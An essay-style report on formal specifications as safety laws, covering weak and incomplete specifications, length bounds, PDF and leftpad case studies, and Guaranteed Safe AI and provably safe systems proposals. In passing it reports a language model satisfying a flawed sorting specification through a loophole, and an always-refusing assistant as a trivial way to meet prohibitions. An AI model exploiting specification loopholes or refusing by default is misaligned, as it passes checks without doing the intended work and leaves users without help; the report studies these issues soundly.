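# Laws as safety specifications: why a complete specification can be harder to write than the program

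## What it means for a program to satisfy a law

A specification defines which behaviours of a program are acceptable. Most specifications consist of a few sentences of prose and many requirements that nobody wrote down. In formal verification, the specification is mathematical. A person or, often today, an AI system proves that everything the program can do satisfies it, and a machine checks the proof. Engineers have verified chips, a C compiler and an operating-system kernel in this way, and for about a decade researchers have wanted to do the same for AI. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) described the goal as AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically specified requirements.

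Proof is attractive because it covers every input at once, whereas a test tries only one. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, pointed out that "this program meets this specification" is a statement about all the computations that could take place under the program's control. He also called a program by itself "no more than half a conjecture", the other half being the specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof can still be valid, but it doesn't show that the program does what people need.

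The specifications in this report are laws in two senses. A law can be an equation or logical formula that must hold for every input, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the list". It can also be a legal rule, such as the rule that a driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Both are general rules, and people write them before seeing the cases they will apply to. A machine can check the formula without judgement, but somebody has to decide what distance was safe to apply the traffic rule.

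### The set of behaviours a specification allows

For a program that takes an input and returns an output, a specification has two parts. The precondition is what must be true of the input, and whoever calls the program must ensure it. The postcondition is what must then be true of the output. Binary search, which looks up a word by repeatedly halving a list, has the precondition that the list is in order. Its postcondition is that the number it returns is the word's position. If the caller passes it an unsorted list, any result satisfies the specification.

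Write one behaviour as a pair (x, y), an input with the output it produced. For a specification S, the set Allowed(S) contains every pair for which either x fails the precondition or x and y together meet the postcondition. A program satisfies S when every pair it can produce lies in Allowed(S). There is also a second set, Intended: the pairs that the person who wanted the program would accept. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, compare specifications with intentions in this way, and two possible faults follow from the comparison:

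- S is too weak where Allowed(S) contains a behaviour outside Intended.
- S is too strong where it excludes a behaviour inside Intended.

Language models make both mistakes when they write specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a programming-contest problem about pairs of numbers with no common factor. A model wrote a law for it that ruled out only pairs of even numbers, so the law allowed (3, 6), even though both numbers are divisible by 3. For another problem, a model wrote an elaborate specification that excluded correct solutions.

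Preconditions can be confusing because a stricter precondition makes the whole specification weaker. *SpecRL* (2026) gives a small example, a specification for finding the largest number in an array. Its postcondition allows any sufficiently large number. Its precondition also excludes empty arrays, even though the program's behavior on them is well defined, so the specification allows a program to do anything with them.

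A law that is too weak is underspecified. A specification S is complete if it allows exactly the intended behaviours, so that Allowed(S) and Intended are the same set. A complete specification can allow many outputs for one input. For example, if someone asks for any route under ten kilometres, many routes are intended. Some papers define the word differently. Dai and colleagues call a specification complete if it admits every intended behaviour, even if it also admits others, while *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the word for a specification that rejects wrong programs.

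### Why a proof cannot reveal either fault

Let Beh be the set of behaviours a program can produce. The user wants Beh ⊆ Intended, but the proof establishes Beh ⊆ Allowed(S), where Allowed(S) is the set of behaviours the specification S permits. Inferring the first from the second also requires Allowed(S) ⊆ Intended, which no prover can establish because Intended is not one of its inputs. Seshia and colleagues list a verifier's inputs as a model of the system, a model of its environment (which the AI safety literature calls a world model) and the property to check. The verifier answers yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the answer is no. As Dai and colleagues observe, only the user knows the intended set.

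*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A program computes the fewest rungs one must add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its postcondition requires only that the result is zero or more. Dafny accepts both the correct program and one that always returns 0, so its acceptance is no evidence about which of them the user has. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the correct answer is 462.

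The same paper offers a partial check. Its tool calls a program twice on the same input, hides the code so that Dafny can use only the postcondition, and has Dafny try to prove that the two results agree. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one output for each input. Of 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks, 3,323 had specifications that allowed more than one. The check is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure agreement with Intended. The law "increment x by returning x − 1" would pass because it allows exactly one output, and a route planner's specification would fail if it deliberately left a choice.

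A failed proof is ambiguous too. The program may be wrong, the specification may be too strong for a correct program, or the proof search may have run out of time (no algorithm settles every such question), and these cases look much alike from the outside. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a faulty program should fail against a specification that is faithful to the requirement. If the program passes, either the specification is too weak or its author has copied the program's mistake into it. Contradictory preconditions are the extreme case of a weak specification. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports that some groups of students using a verification tool changed their specifications without understanding them and ended up with preconditions that no state could meet. Their programs verified because there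 were no valid executions left to check.

All of this matters just as much now that proofs are cheap. For ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer wrote a file decompressor in the language Lean and stated a four-part law about one of its internal tables. Several language models could prove the law in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The post argues that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. Whether the statement is right is a separate question, and an old one. Dijkstra's *A position paper on Software Reliability* distinguished the formalised question of whether a program meets its specification from the unformalised question of whether a tool that meets it is pleasant to use in its actual surroundings. He declined to call either more important.

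### Three small laws and their gaps

A type is the simplest specification most programmers write. In Haskell, the type Int -> Int means that a function takes an integer and returns an integer, and the compiler checks this automatically. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) defines a function called inc, for "increment", with the body x − 1. The function satisfies its type even though it subtracts 1 instead of adding it.

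The missing law is inc(x) > x, which rules out x − 1 but not x + 2 or x + 1000. The law inc(x) = x + 1 rules those out too, but then the specification just repeats the program. Requiring inc(x) to be the smallest integer greater than x determines the same output without saying how to compute it.

The law is now too strong for integers of fixed size. These have a largest value, and inc cannot return anything greater, so no function can satisfy the law for every x. The law needs a precondition that x is below the maximum. The meaning of "increment" doesn't determine what inc should do at the maximum.

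The obvious law for a sorting function is that no element of its output is larger than the next. *The Specification Spectrum* includes a test of this law to illustrate a technique in which a tool runs a program on thousands of random inputs and checks a general property each time. A function that always returns the empty list would pass this test, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order.

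A language model has used a hole of this kind. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which sets models to write programs together with proofs, includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the output to be in order and also required, for every value v, that v is in the output exactly when v is in the input and occurs once in the output. The second condition was meant to make every input value appear once, but an empty output also satisfies it, because both sides of the condition are then false for every v. The law allows any ordered selection of distinct values from the input. For the input 3, 1, 3, it allows the correct output 1, 3, but also 1 alone, 3 alone, or the empty list.

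For ordinary sorting, the missing law is that the output is a permutation of the input, so every value occurs equally often in both. Requiring only equal length is not enough, because 1, 1, 1 would then be an acceptable result of sorting 3, 1, 2. The permutation law is also harder to prove than sortedness. In *The AutoProof Verifier*, all the student groups except those with inconsistent specifications could prove that their output was sorted, but they had the most trouble proving that it was a permutation of the input.

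With both laws in place, a list of integers has only one acceptable output. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) contains the argument. Two ordered permutations of the same list must both begin with its smallest element. Removing that element from both leaves two ordered permutations of the same shorter list, and repeating this until the lists are empty shows that the original permutations were identical.

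Laws that allow only one answer when sorting integers can allow several for other types. If staff records are sorted by surname, two people called Smith can appear in either order. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a language whose compiler uses a language model to write programs from specifications. To show that sorting has a single answer, the model must prove that the comparison is a total order, one that never ties two different elements. The verifier flags the problem for any type where this is false. A user who wants the Smiths to keep their original order has to add a law for it. None of these laws limits running time. A program could try every arrangement of the list until it found one that satisfied them all, though twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

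A lossless compressor must satisfy the round-trip law decompress(compress(x)) = x for every input x. A program whose two functions return their input unchanged satisfies this law, even though it compresses nothing.

lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, uses this law. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of its main theorems. For any data smaller than one gigabyte (the precondition), decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. lean-zip does compress data, and its proofs cover more than the round trip. Testing found bugs only outside what the proofs covered.

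The obvious law to add, that the output is shorter than the input, cannot hold for every input. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two different files would have to share a compressed form, and decompress could return only one of them. *Impossibly good compression* uses this pigeonhole argument against programs advertised as beating the limit. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996), which defines the format inside gzip files, mentions the same limit. The format allows a block to be marked "no compression" and hold the raw bytes, which adds at most 5 bytes per 32K-byte block. A compressor that marked every block this way would conform to the format and pass the round trip, but it would make every file slightly longer.

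People want a compressor to shrink ordinary files. English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, according to Deutsch's figures, but turning that into a law would require a definition of English text. A list of sample files with target sizes is easy to check, but a compressor could meet the targets by storing copies of the samples, replacing each with a short code and leaving all other files unchanged. Requiring output no longer than that of a reference compressor works better, but the specification then includes a compressor.

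### Prohibitions and duties

The empty list and the unchanged file illustrate a more general point about doing nothing, which requires looking at programs that keep running, such as the controller of a car. A behaviour of such a program is a history, meaning a sequence of events with no fixed end. Laws about histories take two basic forms. A prohibition requires that something never happen, for example that the car never hit a pedestrian. If the program breaks a prohibition, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the breach. A duty requires that something eventually happen, for example that the car eventually arrive. No finite stretch of history breaks a duty of this kind, since the car might still arrive. Computer scientists call the two forms safety properties and liveness properties.

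We call a prohibition pure if it forbids only acts of the program itself. A program that does nothing satisfies every pure prohibition, because breaking one requires performing a forbidden act. So adding more pure prohibitions can never exclude the idle program. One property that Seshia and colleagues give as easy to state is that a self-driving car keeps a minimum distance from any object while in motion, and a car that never moves satisfies it.

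Many laws that begin with "never" are not pure. A reactor can overheat because its controller did nothing, so "never let the reactor overheat" implies a duty to act, and proving that a program satisfies it requires a world model that covers how reactors heat up. The wording matters a good deal for AI. "Never kill anyone" and "never let anyone die" look similar, but an idle machine satisfies only the first.

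A duty to arrive is loose without a deadline, because arriving in a thousand years would satisfy it. Adding a deadline means the duty can be written as a prohibition, such as "never more than two seconds between seeing an obstacle and braking", which the idle program breaks. Dafny builds in one duty by accepting a program only if it finishes on every input that meets the precondition. Otherwise, a program that looped forever would satisfy any postcondition, because it would never return a wrong output.

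Once the car has a duty to arrive, it has to leave the garage, and whoever writes its specification has to think of every unwanted way of arriving and will miss some. The four main views of laws as safety specifications differ on whether to write the missing laws however much work that takes, settle for a few proved prohibitions, leave the gap between Allowed(S) and Intended to interpretation, or give up on closing it with checkable rules.

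## The view that a complete specification is as hard to write as the program

Many programmers doubt that writing laws instead of code saves work. If a specification allows only the intended behaviours, its author has to make every decision about behaviour that the programmer would have made. On this view, a complete specification takes about as much work as the program, sometimes much more, and its author is just as likely to make mistakes. A proof that an AI system satisfies its specification would then move most of the risk from the code to the laws.

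The view is decades older than language models. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), Dijkstra doubted the hope, held by some in the 1970s, that programming computers in people's native languages would soon be possible and would make life easier. He argued that working across an interface takes effort on both sides, and that formal notation rules out nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. If computers had only ever accepted natural language, he guessed, people might have needed a few thousand years to get back to a usable formal system. Being precise takes the effort, whether people call the result a program or a specification.

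In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) distinguished algorithms from working systems. An algorithm such as sorting has a short specification that stays the same for decades. The specifications of real systems, they wrote, are "frequently of the same order of magnitude as the systems themselves" and change daily. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. They gave no measurements to support the general claim. They also thought that no real system could be verified. The verified compiler and kernel have since shown that this was wrong, but it was a claim about proofs, not the length of specifications.

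Swartout and Balzer disputed the usual advice to finish the specification before starting on the program. They argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) that programmers discover parts of the specification while they build. For example, storing a stack in a fixed block of memory gives it a maximum depth, and somebody then has to decide what should happen when the stack is full.

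Smith (1985) wrote in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a conference on accidental nuclear war, that specifications are "very much like programs" and have bugs of their own. His example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The law A × B = C is incomplete because it lets the program answer 1 and 14 when C is 14. If the law also forbids 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14.

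### A specification that reads like code

OpenAI's Symphony is a program that assigns tasks to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. OpenAI presents it as an example of generating software from a specification. The specification is a text file, and OpenAI suggests giving it to a coding agent and asking the agent to write Symphony in any programming language.

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez examined the file and found that much of it was code presented as a specification. One part lists the fields of a database record with their types. Another gives the waiting time before a retry as a formula, 10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1) milliseconds up to a maximum. The file also repeats configuration settings only to help a coding agent, and contains whole procedures in pseudocode.

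Gonzalez then followed the instructions and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a version in Haskell. The result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program ran without error messages but made no progress on a test task, creating an empty repository.

The specification is one sixth the length of Symphony's own code, so writing it instead of the code could save a lot of work. But Gonzalez argues that this specification was too short to work reliably, and that adding the missing detail would bring it closer to the length of the code. The end point would be like the map in a Borges story that is the same size as the empire it depicts. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* similarly argues that a formal specification precise enough to generate a program from is much harder to write than an abstract one, because its author loses a level of abstraction.

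This was one attempt with one agent, in a fairly uncommon language, and a build can fail because of the agent as well as the specification. Agents have also improved since March 2026. In the *Djinnlang* experiments in September, an agent built a whole compiler from a formal specification on the first attempt, after the researchers had corrected mistakes in the draft. But that specification was 4,088 lines long and the code was 4,715, which fits Gonzalez's claim about length, though the researchers hadn't tried to keep the specification short.

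Even a long specification doesn't guarantee agreement. Gonzalez gives the example of YAML, a common format for configuration files. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, but most programs that read it still don't fully conform.

### Systems with no specification to write down

Gonzalez complains that precise specifications take too much work. Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, which does formal verification for clients, thinks most software cannot be given a precise and coherent specification at all. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it verifies GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. That would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it because they have already verified another compiler. Nobody would know what to prove if the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead.

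According to Dodds, useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe behaviour at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it. Designers and users agree with them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) have such specifications and are also the main successes of formal verification. Browsers and word processors don't have them. Dodds adds that the easy cases are easy only because of half a century of work on specification tools. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues gave compilers as an example of programs whose specifications fill volumes that nobody believes are complete, so programs that seem hard to specify can later become easy cases.

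Dodds's main example is PDF, which ought to be easy to specify. Peter Wyatt of the PDF Association, the industry body that helps develop the standard, calls the specification the "law" that defines a valid PDF file. The current version is 1,000 pages of English. According to Galois' *Room for Disagreement*, the first edition of that version took more than nine years to produce, and about 60 programs now display PDF files.

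In 2018, DARPA, the US defence research agency, was starting the SafeDocs programme to detect invalid or malicious documents. One aim, according to the PDF Association's *DARPA's SafeDocs initiative* (2018), was to work out the syntax that software accepts in practice, including syntax that breaks the standard. Galois spent several years in the programme trying to formalise PDF. The usual notations for describing formats were too weak, because an early part of a PDF file can determine how to read a later part. So Galois built a new language, DaeDaLus, in which a definition determines whether any given file belongs to the format.

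Engineers writing definitions in DaeDaLus found a gap that had been in the PDF specification since its first version in 1993. A page can contain small images with settings such as width and height. Each setting has a full name and an abbreviation, so the width can appear as Width or W. The standard forbade using the same name twice but had no rule for an image that gave both Width and W with different values. The engineers noticed this when they tried to simplify their definition by treating the full and short names as one.

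A test file contained eight images, two with only full or only short names and six with conflicting settings. Six well-known viewers displayed the file in very different ways, and individual viewers were inconsistent from one setting to the next. The standard could sensibly have excluded files that give both names, made the last value count, or always given the full name precedence. A working group of the PDF Association decided that the abbreviation takes precedence.

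That gap was easy to close once found, but the files themselves were a bigger problem. Users blame the viewer when a file won't open, so every viewer repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Wyatt notes that programmers also learn the format by studying existing files, which spreads the faults. According to the PDF Association, SafeDocs researchers found that 20% of existing files use features beyond the PDF version they declare. Dodds reports that in a large collection, some files were clearly good and some clearly malicious, but nobody could tell which the majority were.

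By the end of the project, the formal specification matched neither what real viewers do nor what they ought to do, and it was unclear how to write one that people would accept. Dodds concludes that PDF has no sharp boundary that anyone could formalise. This goes a little further than the evidence, because the working group settled the question about image names by picking an answer and could in principle settle the others the same way. But a formal PDF specification would then consist largely of new decisions, and many existing files or viewers might not conform to them.

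### A lower bound on length

Part of the view has a mathematical proof. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data as, roughly, the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. The same idea applies to behaviour. For a formal specification S, let |S| be its length and L(S) the length of the shortest program that satisfies it.

Suppose that at least one program provably satisfies S, and that S contains no law about running time. Then the following procedure turns S into a program:

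1. Store the text of S.
2. Go through all possible proofs, starting with the shortest.
3. Stop at the first valid proof that some program p satisfies S.
4. Run p on the input.

The procedure is a program. It satisfies S because it gives the same output as p, assuming that the proof system proves only true statements. Its length is |S| plus a constant c, which covers the search instructions, a proof checker and an interpreter, and doesn't depend on S. The shortest program that satisfies S can't be longer than this one, so L(S) ≤ |S| + c. This means that |S| ≥ L(S) − c, so a specification can't be much shorter than the shortest program that satisfies it.

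*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives a construction of this kind. It starts from an algorithm or a formal specification and searches for programs that are provably equivalent to it and provably fast. The proof system being searched can't prove the search program itself correct, so that proof has to come from outside the system.

Therefore, no short set of laws can fully specify complicated behaviour. If the French railway's 3,000 pay rates follow no pattern, every program that computes the pay correctly must contain them, and so must every specification that permits only correct pay. Gonzalez's title is close to literally true, because a fixed search procedure is enough to turn a sufficiently detailed specification into a program.

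The bound is weak for small programs, because c is the size of a proof checker and an interpreter, perhaps a few thousand lines. It is also weak for underspecified laws, which very short programs can satisfy.

### Why a specification can be far longer than a program

No similar limit applies in the other direction, because a program has to produce only one acceptable response to each input, while a complete specification has to separate all the acceptable responses from all the unacceptable ones.

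Suppose an assistant either helps with a request or refuses, and 20 yes-or-no features describe each request, such as whether it concerns medicine and whether the user is a child. Refusing is always acceptable, but helping is acceptable only for some combinations of features. A complete specification must determine whether helping is acceptable for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but a one-line program that always refuses satisfies it.

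If helping is wrong exactly when two particular features are both present, one sentence specifies the answer in all million cases. If the answers follow no pattern, a specification can't be much shorter than the full table, which can be written as a string of 1,048,576 ones and zeros. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) represents a property of programs in the same way, with one bit for each program, and notes that no program much shorter than 1,000 bits can produce a random string of 1,000 bits. This follows from the same counting argument that shows no compressor can shrink every file. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

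The table would fit in a small file of 131,072 bytes, but filling it in would take a person more than eight years at one decision a minute, eight hours every working day. Each additional feature would double the time.

Real requirements have plenty of pattern, so a million decisions is the worst case. The example also depends on letting the program be overcautious. If the user wants help whenever helping is acceptable, the program has to get every case right too, and it needs the same million bits. If some unnecessary refusals are acceptable, the programmer can avoid the difficult cases, for example by helping only with requests that have none of the 20 features, but the author of a complete specification still has to decide them.

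### Surroundings, unforeseen cases and pairs of rules

Laws about effects in the world also need a world model. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals had bounced off the rising moon. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have revealed the problem, because the designers hadn't thought of the moon when they modelled the world.

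Smith also imagines a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer asks for a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. The contract allows a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, or one that flings projectiles when the door opens. It is also too strict, because a good refrigerator violates the contract when it is unplugged or has a running toaster inside. To fix this, the buyer has to specify proper use. People can use short contracts because both sides fill the gaps with common sense, which a proof checker lacks.

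Some cases are hard because nobody has considered them. Dodds describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they have never thought about that situation. If they do allow it, they will have to permit another behaviour that they haven't thought about either. A programmer can finish without discussing such cases, because code does something in every case, whether or not anyone chose it. The six PDF viewers, for example, all did something with an image that had two widths. The author of a complete specification has to choose deliberately. Dodds writes that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," so although a language model could draft the laws, people would still have to make these choices.

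Rules that are clear on their own can also conflict. For example, a household robot might have one rule to keep medicines locked away and another to bring its owner whatever she asks for, and neither rule determines what it should do when she asks for her pills. According to Structure and Guarantees, a newsletter by a formal-verification engineer, a specification with N separate concerns may require about N² cases in the proof, because every pair may interact. The exact number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2, so 40 rules make 780 pairs, plus 9,880 groups of three if those matter too.

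All 780 pairs of rules have to be checked, but most never apply in the same situation, so far fewer will need a new law. Ranking the rules from 1 to 40 would settle every direct conflict. Programmers often do this without noticing, since a program working through a chain of tests acts on the first one that matches. But a fixed ranking fails when the right choice depends on the circumstances. The robot should probably fetch the pills if they are the owner's prescription, but probably not if she has already taken today's dose.

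The newsletter suggests a way to avoid some complicated laws. If engineers verify a program together with its compiler and the hardware, the rules of the programming language become an internal detail that nobody has to trust as part of the top-level specification. The engineer hopes to do something similar with human values, by keeping models of people inside the AI system and out of its top-level laws. This works for compilers because the finished system has a simpler purpose than its parts, but it is much less clear that laws that never mention people could protect them.

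### The leftpad proofs

A tiny function called leftpad illustrates these difficulties together. It pads the front of a text until it reaches a given length, so padding "cat" to five with hyphens gives "--cat". A project run by Computer Things's author collects formally verified versions of leftpad. Their proofs establish that the output is as long as the requested length or the original text, whichever is longer.

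*Breaking “provably correct” Leftpad* tests four of the verified versions on six short inputs, padding each to a length of ten. On every input, at least two of the versions gave different results. The table shows how many hyphens each version added for four of the inputs.

| Input | Expected | Java | Haskell and Lean | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treble clef sign | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Hebrew letter with three marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
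| "résumé", accents built into the letters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| "résumé", accents stored separately | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The versions differ in what they count as length. Java counts 16-bit units, and a treble clef takes two. Haskell and Lean count code points, the numbered entries in the Unicode text standard. They can count é as one or two, because Unicode can represent it as a single entry or as an e followed by an accent. The Rust version counted bytes because of how the tester had converted the text, and a different conversion would have matched Haskell and Lean. An unverified Swift version, which ChatGPT wrote from a one-line request, got all six inputs right because Swift counts characters roughly as readers see them.

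People mostly use leftpad to make columns of text line up, so the missing law is that the output is visually aligned. Proving that means reasoning about Unicode text, and Computer Things notes that the core Unicode specification is 1,243 pages long. Most emoji and many Chinese characters take up two columns in a fixed-width font, so counting characters as readers see them gives the wrong padding, and the Swift version fails too. In other fonts, five vertical bars are narrower than five Ms. A complete law would also have to cover fonts and the software that draws them.

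Comparing a program of a few lines with a specification of more than a thousand pages is a little unfair, because the short program doesn't satisfy the complete law. The length bound implies that any program that did would need much of the same information about characters and their widths. An easier option is to add a precondition that the text contains only unaccented English letters, digits and punctuation, in a fixed-width font. The simple law about length then guarantees alignment, but the proof no longer covers Hebrew or accented words such as "résumé".

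### Where the specification is much shorter

Some specifications are far shorter than the programs people use. Smith's factoring law needs only a condition that both factors are greater than 1 and a precondition that C has such factors, and it still fits on one line with both added. A short program satisfies it by trying every number, so the length bound holds. But that program would take longer than the age of the universe to factor a typical 600-digit number from cryptography. Practical programs for factoring large numbers have many thousands of lines, and much of that code exists only to save time. The proof-searching program behind the length bound is even less practical.

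A file system also has a short main law. Users see named files, each a sequence of bytes, and reading a file should return whatever a program last wrote to it. The code has to place data on the disk, keep copies in memory and reorder requests, none of which appears in the law. The specification gets longer if it also covers power failures, because it then has to include rules for which half-finished writes may survive.

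In *Djinnlang*, two coding agents were given the same 70-line specification of a Sudoku solver, which determines the answer to every puzzle. One agent's first version was 76 lines long and failed to finish a set of hard puzzles within 15 minutes. The other agent's optimised version was 448 lines long and finished them in 0.13 seconds. The specification is almost as long as the slow program but less than a sixth as long as the fast one.

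A specification can leave out whatever exists only to make a program fast, but it has to include the complexity that users see. This helps to explain why the measured lengths of specifications vary so much between kinds of verified system. A general-purpose AI assistant is closer to a browser or a payroll program than to a file system, since people care about nearly everything it says and does. Developers train such an assistant on examples rather than writing it line by line, so a complete specification of its behaviour could easily take more human work than the system itself.

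## The view that a few proved safety properties are enough

One view is that people should prove the few properties whose failure would be disastrous and accept that the specification is incomplete everywhere else. A company that lets an AI system run its power grid cares about thousands of things, including costs, repairs and the noise from its substations. It can leave nearly all of them out of the laws and still ask for a proof that the system never overloads a line. A wasteful system would lose the company money, but an overloaded line could start a fire.

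Let Safe be the set of behaviours that cause no disaster. Most useless behaviour is harmless, so Safe is much larger than Intended. A proof of safety needs Allowed(S) ⊆ Safe, but the two sets don't have to match, so whoever writes S can choose any easily described boundary inside Safe. A speed limit of 3 km/h for a warehouse robot forbids a lot of safe driving, but it means nobody has to work out which speeds are dangerous near which shelves. The length bound doesn't prevent this, because it implies only that some short program satisfies a short set of laws. That program may be useless, but here an AI system does the useful work and the laws only limit what it may do.

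Some proposals only forbid a list of known disasters, with laws such as "never make smallpox DNA". Obeying these laws is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a system can obey all of them and still be dangerous in a way that nobody listed.

### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known version of the view is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate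 to below 0.4% per decade.

For the power grid, their approach would work roughly like this:

1. The AI system proposes an output, such as a schedule for the power stations.
2. The world model gives the possible consequences of following the schedule, including how hot each line could get.
3. The safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable.
4. The verifier looks for a proof that every possible consequence is acceptable, or for an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable one.
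5. The power stations receive the schedule only if the verifier succeeds.

People have to trust the world model, but they don't have to understand or trust the AI system that made the proposal. The world model is needed to connect the system's output, which is a list of numbers, to the law, which is about hot wires. "Safety" here covers whatever requirements matter most, and is broader than the "safety" that computer scientists distinguish from liveness.

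Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table lists their eight levels for the specification, with delivery drone examples added for this report.

| Level | How people obtain the specification | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | The drone flies |
| 1 | Human judges rate behaviour by intuition | A panel watches recorded flights |
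| 2 | People write it in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets it | "Fly considerately" |
| 3 | People write formal laws for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | Never fly above 120 metres |
| 4 | People write formal laws, but neural networks supply some of the concepts | Stay five metres from anything a network classifies as a person |
| 5 | An AI system assembles it from parts that people have all audited | Hundreds of drafted rules, each checked by a person |
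| 6 | People write formal laws for comprehensive properties, with great effort | Never cause harm, with "harm" and "cause" defined |
| 7 | It encodes everything people might want in every context | A complete specification for all purposes |

Gonzalez and Dodds think people can't realistically write a Level 7 specification, but the approach doesn't require one. Many useful laws are at Level 3, and the paper's examples include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places. Level 4 allows more interesting laws but has an obvious weakness, since the drone's proof covers only people whom the network recognises as people.

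World models range from Level 0, which has no explicit model, through learned simulators and causal models that experts have audited, to Level 4, where models are proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Level 5 again has no model, because the law must hold in every possible world. The suggested model of human behaviour leaves open what people will do, so the verifier has to check every possibility. Verifiers range from Level 0, which gives no guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees begin at Level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it hasn't covered.

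A footnote in the paper shows how errors in the world model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a law proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% for an error rate of one in a thousand and 99.9% for one in a million. A long guarantee therefore needs an extremely accurate model, or operators have to renew it often. The paper suggests deploying a system for a limited time and switching it to a safe mode if nobody has verified it again by then.

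Nora Ammann, a co-author, answers critics of the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann writes that the specification usually describes which states a particular system may enter, rather than human preferences as a whole, and that a separate specification covers performance. Engineers call the combination a reach-avoid problem, in which the system has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden state. Requiring the system to reach the goal also rules out a program that does nothing, which would satisfy any specification made up only of prohibitions.

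### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

A slightly older and more ambitious proposal, *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), would have machines throughout society demand a proof before they do anything dangerous. Its title calls this the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do something provably impossible.

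Tegmark and Omohundro build mainly on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it satisfies a specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. They extend this idea from computers to physical machines. A drone or robot would act only if secure hardware inside it verified that the action complied with a formal specification. Further rules would govern who may change the specification and how, for example by a vote.

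They illustrate this with terrorists who want to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. In their proposed world, the design software wouldn't produce anything that wasn't provably safe for humans. If that safeguard failed, other checks would remain. The computer chips wouldn't run uncertified AI programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require their own proof. The attack would have to get past every check, but a mistake shared by several specifications would weaken all the checks that rely on them.

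In their division of labour, people keep control of the specification and use AI to help find omissions, while AI systems discover algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) pointed out that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and that a checker for one proof language takes only 350 lines of Python. He described a small demonstration in which researchers trained a neural network to add binary numbers and a second program extracted the network's method as ordinary code. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

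The last step matters because Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect people to verify large neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They would use networks to discover things and then deploy conventional code. Addition is a very easy test of this, because everyone already knows both the algorithm and the specification. According to Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, his group has since moved on to applying AI-generated verified code to the messaging app Signal, which is closer to real use.

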